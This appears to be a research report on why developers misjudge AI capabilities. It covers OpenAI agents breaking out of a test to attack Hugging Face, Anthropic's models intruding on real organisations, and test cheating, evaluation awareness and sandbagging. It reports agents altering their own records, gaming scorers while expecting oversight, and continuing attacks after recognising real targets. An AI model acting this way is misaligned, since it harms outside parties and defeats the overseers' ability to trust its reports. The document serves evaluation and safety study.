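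The investigators judged that the group had reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar skill probably could not have reached alone. For example, agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended. This is the best evidence that tests of single agents had missed something, but it rests on judgement because nobody ran the same agents separately for comparison. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them.

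The investigation had other limits:

- It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The causes in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response were out of scope.
- The investigators could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.
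- They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR had said that fully investigating such an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six days were enough to establish what the agents did, but the explanation of why they learned to do it still comes mainly from OpenAI.

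In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, listed five things she had been wrong about: the number of agents, the extent of their messaging, their goals, their willingness to help one another and their attempts to alter their own records. All five concern what the agents did with their skills, and she described the incident as a jump in "propensity dimensions". Cotra studies AI risk for a living, so OpenAI's staff may reasonably have been surprised too, although she had not seen the company's internal warnings.

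### What cheating does to the score

In the original ExploitGym test, an AI judge checks that the model reached the hidden text through the specified flaw, but OpenAI didn't run that check. The agents found a way to work out the hidden text for any task within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. They could have submitted it for every task, including the impossible ones, and received a perfect score. They held back because they expected a judge to read their records.

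Cheating of this kind makes a model look better at building exploits than it is. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its tasks (539 to 629) can be solved as intended, so Epoch treats 65% as the maximum. Yet OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once for 700 tasks. The estimate may be too low, or models may have solved at least 71 tasks in ways that the test did not intend. Without the judge, OpenAI's scores don't show which is the case.

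Cheating can also lower a score. Some agents spent their time on the group's projects, damaged their own test environments or gave up their chance of passing to help others. An agent that fails its assigned task but breaks out through a different flaw scores zero, even if the escape took more skill than the task. ExploitGym scores may therefore overstate an agent's ability or fail to reflect a dangerous one.

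### Which kind of error was it?

The evidence is strongest that OpenAI misjudged its models' *propensity*, meaning what they would do with their abilities. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, many of them recognised that it was out of bounds, and different instructions and software made similar behaviour much rarer. OpenAI also let the tests resume on 7 July without monitoring the agents' reasoning, which suggests it did not expect them to break out again. How far training caused the behaviour is less certain, because outsiders have not been able to check.

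There is nearly as strong a case that OpenAI misjudged the *effect* of abilities it had already measured. Tests by AISI and Irregular had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol could take over realistic networks and find unknown flaws, yet OpenAI relied on a package service that its agents could attack. OpenAI's first account of the incident and Brockman's phrase "real-world" both fit this reading.

It is plausible, but unproven, that OpenAI's tests missed an ability. The investigators' judgement about the group's milestones and the arithmetic of sharing support this, while the studies that compared teams and single agents on equal budgets count against it. The break-in happened while OpenAI was still measuring the internal model, so it had to choose the defences before it had the results. OpenAI has not published a score to compare with what happened.

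There is little evidence that forecasts were too low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trends AISI had estimated. But OpenAI had been planning since December for each new model to reach the High threshold, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached it.

To test whether it missed an ability, OpenAI could run the same models in a sealed copy of the environment, first separately and then with a shared channel, using the same total computing budget each time. If the group could break out and the separate agents could not, OpenAI's single-agent tests underestimated what its models could do together. If both could, Epoch was right about the ability, and OpenAI's mistakes were in its defences and in what it expected the models to do.

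## What have other developers acknowledged, and have any erred in the other direction?

Greg Brockman's sentence about underestimating OpenAI's models is unusually direct. Anthropic has come closest, in several statements since 2024, but it has mostly described flaws in its tests or surprise at a result. Statements in which a developer names an earlier estimate and says it was too low are much harder to find.

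### Flaws that Anthropic found in its own tests

The oldest example is Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), which followed a review of the company's first year under the policy. Anthropic had found that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance" in some evaluations. These techniques included chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers give the model several attempts and count the best one. A determined attacker would probably have used such ordinary methods.

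Anthropic judged the risk minimal because its models were still far enough from the thresholds. This is a reasonable defence, since if a model scores 20% on a test and the company would start to worry at 80%, underestimating the score by five points wouldn't change the decision. But the defence weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic drew two lessons from the review, that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance, and neither concerned elicitation.

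By April 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on the distance between its models and the capability threshold in at least one area, AI research. It had used a set of automated research tasks to show that its models fell short, since a model that failed them lacked skills it would need to speed up AI development. But Mythos Preview and the models just before it did so well that the tasks no longer provided that evidence, according to the *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Mythos Preview.

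In the same document, Anthropic wrote that it had discovered "oversights late in our evaluation process" that had put it "at risk of underestimating model capabilities". It added that it might not have found all such problems. This is the nearest Anthropic comes to Brockman's admission, and it is more guarded, since a company can be at risk of an underestimate without having made one. The sentence does not identify the oversights, but Anthropic describes several flaws elsewhere in the document that made scores too low:

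- Because of a bug, some tests limited models to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of working material, even when a model could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model, and corrected the scores. It said the corrections did not change its earlier decisions.
- On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, the grading had marked some correct answers as wrong.
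- In a new test, models had to exploit flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model, did better once testers removed the two most promising flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognised those two as the best candidates, failed to exploit them and neglected the others.

The software around a model can greatly change its evaluation results. In a research task that involves making a piece of code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours, so the same model came out just below the eight-hour mark with the standard scaffold and well above the 40-hour mark with the experimental one.

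Anthropic's hacking scores for Mythos Preview may also be too low, because the company ran the tests at default effort and with extended thinking turned off, although the model had a tool for reasoning between steps. These settings didn't lower its score on Cybench, where it solved every challenge in every attempt. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83% with one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, and more attempts could only have raised that score.

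### Did Anthropic expect Mythos Preview's hacking skill?

Early signs in training led Anthropic to expect a model with strong general abilities. Those signs worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use, which began on 24 February 2026. But Anthropic described the "striking leap" in hacking as something it saw in its testing.

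The testers seem to have noticed the difference quickly. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Bloomberg, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different" (quoted by Tangermann in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*). The team's 15 employees look for dangers by attacking systems themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports that the model caused alarm at the company when it found unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system.

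Mythos Preview reliably turned browser flaws into working exploits. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts during earlier work with Mozilla, which makes Firefox. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of this work, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's ability to combine its findings into complete attacks worried them most in internal testing.

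Two outside accounts suggest why Anthropic may not have made a specific forecast. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* traced the danger to the same general improvements that other developers are pursuing, rather than to specialised training in hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's website, likewise attributed the model's skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A developer that trains a model to hack will probably track its progress, but if the skill arrives as a by-product, the developer learns about it by testing for it.

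Anthropic's safety policy did not provide a forecast either. Its decision summary for Mythos Preview covers four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research. Hacking is not among them, so Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had no hacking rating to revise. Anthropic said its decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from the policy.

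Using its own version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, Anthropic fitted one line to its models' earlier progress and another to their recent progress, then divided the recent slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the point where the trend changed. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Even at the low end, extending the earlier trend would have underestimated recent progress. Anthropic reported this as a change in the trend, but did not cite a forecast of its own that had failed.

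Some critics suspected Anthropic of overestimating its models. Tangermann reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said people were wondering whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf", and that it would lose credibility if the threats never appeared. An outside test supports Anthropic's view. AISI found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field already improving rapidly. AISI had directed the model to attack and given it network access, so the result is evidence of what the model can do, not of what it would do unprompted.

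Sacks's proposed check would also be hard to carry out. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April to let large software and security companies use the model to secure critical software. If no wave of attacks followed, Anthropic might have exaggerated the danger, or the companies might have fixed the flaws in time.

### The three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic announced that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorised access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it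 told the affected organisations it could reach. The two it had reached by the announcement had not noticed anything.

These tests were capture-the-flag exercises run with Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models mostly took the real systems they came across for part of the exercise, and they got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. They found no complex flaws.

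This was therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic had underestimated its models' skill. Mythos Preview had already shown far greater ability in April. Anthropic blamed its own engineering and its partner's, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software and settings around a test). It did not say any capability estimate had been too low.

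Anthropic wrote that a test range containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, and that it needed to change how it models such threats. It had evidently misjudged what an agent could do with a known ability from inside a test environment that held nothing sensitive. The error resembles OpenAI's trust in its package service, although OpenAI's agents had to break out, while Anthropic's found an open connection.

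The other remark concerns propensity. The three incidents involved different models, which reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

| Model | What happened | When it realised the systems might be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in four runs, and reached several hundred rows of production data | It recognised this in all four runs and continued |
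| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems | It noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |

Anthropic said the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed about its surroundings. It also noted that the newest model behaved best, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend. Describing the whole episode as an operational failure is most convincing for the internal model and least convincing for Opus 4.7, because being told it had no internet access does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after working out that it did.

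Google and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that models had entered outside systems during tests. Neither company is known to have said how the models' actions compared with what it had expected. Without that comparison, the incidents show that confinement failed but provide little evidence about the companies' estimates of their models.

### Precautionary ratings before August 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stronger set of protections, its ASL-3 safeguards. It had said in 2024 that it would require these for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in its earlier models but concluded that it could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had the ability.

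OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It rated the product High in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both determinations were precautionary, since neither company withdrew an earlier estimate.

In April 2026, almost a year after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it was still hard to be confident about whether a model passes its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and it applied strong safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway. Such a precaution can become permanent, because if no one misuses the model, the company cannot easily tell whether its safeguards worked or whether the model was never dangerous enough to need them.

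Overestimates are hard to find. A developer may learn from a break-in that it rated a model too low, but if it rated the model too high, it may see only slower releases and annoyed customers, neither of which proves the rating wrong.

### Estimates that were too high

Anthropic has reported one clear case of overestimating a model. During the first weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit.

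These claims mattered because Anthropic was deciding whether the model could speed up AI research enough to cross a threshold, which it describes roughly as compressing two years of progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive on average, but Anthropic estimated that it would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Faster work on individual tasks does not remove the need for computing power to test promising ideas.

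Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions.

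Anthropic examined claims that the model had done something impressive, and acknowledged that its focus on positive claims introduced some selection bias. Such checks would tend to catch exaggerated contributions and miss those that nobody had noticed or credited to the model. An estimate checked only for exaggeration may therefore still be too low.

Mythos Preview improved more in some areas than in others. Experts graded plans that people had made with its help in a simulated biological disaster and found the results consistent with those of earlier models. On one automated biology test, it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic had assumed that the model's large improvement in hacking would carry over to biology, it would have overestimated the model's ability there.

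Company leaders have also admitted overestimating how fast AI would advance. In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. In August, the month of Brockman's post, Sam Altman said that he had been "too ambitious on timelines".

Altman was talking more about the economy than about the models, and the two can move at different speeds. A company may have a capable model and still need years to change its procedures, train its staff and decide what the model is allowed to do. The summary of *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, an episode of the interview podcast Conversations with Tyler, describes Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as "repeatedly underestimating AI progress", which is the programme's wording, not his. Yet he predicted economic growth of 3–5%, not the 20–30% that some enthusiasts expect. His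 case shows that Altman's admission and Brockman's do not contradict each other, since OpenAI could have expected too much of the economy and too little of its models' hacking.

### The cases compared

| Who and when | Earlier estimate | Later finding | Words used | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Models far below the thresholds | Standard techniques might have raised some scores | "slightly better model performance" | Ability missed in tests, probably small |
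| Anthropic, April 2026, on its tests | Scores from its existing evaluations | Flaws in the evaluation process | "at risk of underestimating model capabilities" | Ability nearly missed in tests |
| Anthropic, April 2026, on hacking | No forecast cited | Far ahead of Opus 4.6 | "striking leap" | Surprise, with no admitted error |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Test environment cut off from the internet | Three organisations breached | "harness and operational failure" | Security, with some misjudged effect and propensity |
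| Anthropic, May 2025, on Opus 4 | None withdrawn | Threshold not ruled out | | Precaution |
| OpenAI, July 2025, on ChatGPT agent | None withdrawn | No definitive evidence either way | | Precaution |
| Anthropic staff, early 2026 | Mythos Preview had made major research contributions alone | Contributions smaller or different | "have not held up" | Overestimate of ability |
| Zuckerberg, July 2026 | Faster progress in agents | Slower progress | | Forecast too high |
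| Altman, August 2026 | Faster change | Slower change | "too ambitious on timelines" | Forecast too high, mainly for the economy |

The row counts don't show that developers underestimate their models more often than they overestimate them, or that Anthropic makes more errors than its competitors. Anthropic appears so often partly because its policy requires it to publish a discussion whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed. A company that published less would have fewer errors on record.

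Developers also find only the incidents they look for. Anthropic's intrusions had gone unnoticed since April, and it searched for them because OpenAI had disclosed its own. If OpenAI had not disclosed its intrusions, the July row might be missing. The lack of a disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a company's estimates were right.

Developers also have different incentives to admit different kinds of error. Admitting that a model hacks better than expected can help sell it to security teams, as with Brockman's post. Admitting that agents are progressing slowly may worry investors, so Zuckerberg's statement is more credible than the opposite claim would have been. Anthropic's list of flaws in its own tests is the most useful of these disclosures, because it gives enough detail for outsiders to see how a score came out too low. But only Anthropic could say whether correcting the flaws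 would have changed a decision, and it said that fixing the bug that had limited the models' working material did not.

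## Why do evaluations miss abilities that a model has?

A test score depends on the model, the software around it (the scaffold), the computing power available to it and the rules for marking its work. When Anthropic changed the scaffold on one research task, Opus 4.6's result more than doubled. Testers can't observe the most a model could do, so they can only improve the conditions and see how far the score rises. That rise is a minimum estimate of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test first measured and what the model can do, because someone may later find better conditions.

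### What the model can remember

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games from ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long.

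| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the other, a gap of 37 points. Astra did far better on the other harness with its reasoning setting at "none" than on the Standard harness at full effort. The better results also cost less, so a tester would not have closed the gap by spending more on the Standard harness.

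OpenAI had explained the mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and a few short notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI fixed both problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

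OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and now reports both results. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models and believes a future human-level AI should be able to win under those conditions. That is reasonable for a contest, but the score with OpenAI's features matters more for a safety decision, because anyone who pays for the model can use them.

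### How much computing power it gets

Most tests of agents stop a model once it has used a set number of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, reported that such limits caused tests to miss some of the hacking ability of recent models. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so such testing is expensive because evaluators repeat many tasks many times.

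AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that would show how dangerous a model is. One of AISI's simulated company networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

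A model's token budget can greatly change its measured *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier given the longest task in its hacking suite as 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is probably an extrapolation beyond any task the models attempted.

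More computing power doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from AISI, compared the budgets that published tests usually allow with much larger ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
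| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the mathematics result is based on only 12 problems. Scores on the coding tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests were already large. On hacking challenges, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

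Feedback explains some of the differences. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit an answer many times, and in half the runs they told it whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker can see whether an exploit works, but a patient can't check a medical answer so easily. AISI also found the largest gains where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes. A test with a small budget is therefore especially likely to underestimate a model's hacking ability.

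### Ten attempts instead of one

A tester can also give a model several separate attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Suppose that a model solves 30% of tasks when it gets one attempt at each. If every attempt had a 30% chance of success, regardless of the task and of what happened before, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.3)^10 = 1 − 0.028 ≈ 97%

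If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a test on any independent try, it would solve nearly all of them given ten tries each, even though a developer might find a 30% score reassuring.

Real attempts do not behave like this, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 30% score might always solve 15% of the tasks, never solve 55%, and solve each of the remaining 30% half the time. It would still average 15% + 15% = 30% on one attempt, but repeated attempts would help much less.

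| Attempts per task | If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed | With the mixture above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 45% |

Ten attempts raise the second model from 30% to 45%, and a thousand would raise it no further. That increase still matters if a developer's warning threshold is 40%. Developers can find out which column describes a model only by running the extra attempts and recording the results for each task.

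The 97% figure leaves out any learning from one attempt to the next, so the true ceiling could be higher. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did pass on what they had learned. But ten attempts help an attacker only if he can recognise the successful one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's first or last answer instead of any correct one, success rates fell on most of their tests.

### Further training

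A model's ability can also grow after its developer has finished the main, expensive part of training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which is a short round of additional training on chosen examples. They estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much, and some to more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

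A year later, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and three co-authors trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. A normal test, without the password, would have missed the hidden ability completely. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples often restored it in full, but the method was less reliable without good examples. That limitation matters more as models improve, because people can't write good examples of work they can't do themselves.

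OpenAI reserves such training mainly for models whose weights it plans to publish, which seems reasonable only as long as nobody steals the weights of its other models.

### Refusals and early versions

A model that refuses a harmful request gets the same score as a model that can't carry it out. A test of the American model whose safeguards made it useless to Hugging Face would have shown very little hacking skill. Testers therefore ask for a version that doesn't refuse. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version. An outside tester who has only the public product can't tell whether a low score comes from refusal or inability, and a user who finds a way past the refusals will have access to the ability that the test missed.

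Testers may also receive a model before its developer has finished training it. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Anyone who relied on AISI's first report would have underrated the model, even though AISI had correctly measured the version it tested. METR's published time horizon for Mythos Preview is also labeled "early".

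### Faulty tests and tests that are too easy

Models sometimes fail because the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that the industry used for years to measure coding skill. OpenAI audited 138 of them that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% (about 82 problems) had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for an excellent programmer. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the automatic check required particular details of the code and rejected other solutions that worked. Other checks tested for things that the problem did not specify.

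The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. Even so, if all 82 faulty problems out of the 500 were impossible, an honest model could score at most about 84%. A developer might read the missing 16 points as a weakness in the model.

OpenAI then encouraged others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but when it audited that benchmark, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This may help explain why SWE-Bench Pro scores barely rose when AISI nearly doubled the budget, since more computing power doesn't help a model pass a broken check. OpenAI said that such faults can distort decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Hacking tests have a similar problem, as some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve as intended.

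A sound test can also become too easy. METR gives models software tasks that it has also given to people, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To find it, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

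METR's test had too few long tasks to measure Mythos Preview precisely. The Decoder reported that only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI had the same problem with its hacking tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, even with a small token budget. Both tests could establish a minimum for a model's ability, but not how far the model exceeded it.

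The choice of tasks also affects estimates for weaker models. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed (METR, 2026). By November METR had added tasks that take people far longer, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

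### How to score a model that cheats

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sometimes the model found a way to learn about the hidden checks, and in one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR explained on 26 June that the result depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

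| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | What is wrong with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly, and METR may not have caught every case |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) | No data remain for several of the long tasks that matter most |
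| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | It credits the model with work it did not do, and lies far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer noted in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that the first figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while the third is more than twenty times higher.

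A better rule would not solve the problem, because it would not show how the model would have done on those tasks without cheating. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. A different prompt might also change the result, since METR believes the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the break-in, was not far beyond other leading models in software and AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for speeding up AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, so the assessment rested partly on extrapolation. It did not cover hacking. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.

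Models differ greatly in how often they cheat, which complicates comparisons between companies. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure this. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. If testers count cheating as failure, they risk underrating Grok far more than Claude.

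### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) ("OpenAI admitted that its AI models detect when they are being evaluated") reports on OpenAI's published account of the problem. Each generation of models detects tests more easily, from made-up data, inconsistent replies from software tools, or obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. A test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor.

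A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November, compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test with how they behaved in similar situations in real use, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's Codex. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although people usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is watching.

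The researchers traced this to what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it did so 61.3% of the time. When it wrongly guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it respected the warnings only 22.8% of the time. Confusing cases may explain some of that difference, since they could lead both to wrong guesses and to poor behaviour. The researchers also warned that the test cases approximately matched real ones and that they had tested only six models.

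Hsu and Arnesen measured propensity, so their result doesn't show how much awareness of being tested lowers ability scores, but the same mechanism could easily affect them. A model that mistakes an exercise in finding flaws for a test of its restraint may hold back and score below its real ability, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone.

A more worrying possibility is that a model underperforms deliberately, which is called sandbagging. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, provides some evidence of this. The researchers gave models arithmetic questions and a document indicating that a high score would lead to the removal of that skill. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered fewer questions correctly. The researchers designed the situation to give the models a motive, so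 the experiment shows that models can sandbag but not how often they do it in ordinary tests. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers is one check, as the work with password-locked models suggests, but it can fail where nobody can supply good examples.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more concerned if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary pre-release tests cannot determine whether such a model has improved or is avoiding detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's own systems.

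### Errors that push scores too high

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so their solutions can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI found this kind of contamination, as well as faulty checks. Contamination raises a model's score because the model can pass by recalling a solution that it could not have worked out. Faulty checks lower the score, and the two effects may not cancel out.

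Mistakes in analysis can inflate results too. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to about 20% (METR, 2026). The effect on earlier models was smaller, because results are more sensitive to modeling choices when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the model. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background of someone who does the job every day. If an experienced employee would need one hour for a task that took METR's contractors two, a model's two-hour horizon overstates how much of that employee's work it could do.

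A careless comparison can exaggerate progress even when every score is accurate. When OpenAI launched Astra, news coverage widely compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures came from different harnesses, and admitted that it had made the same comparison itself. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large.

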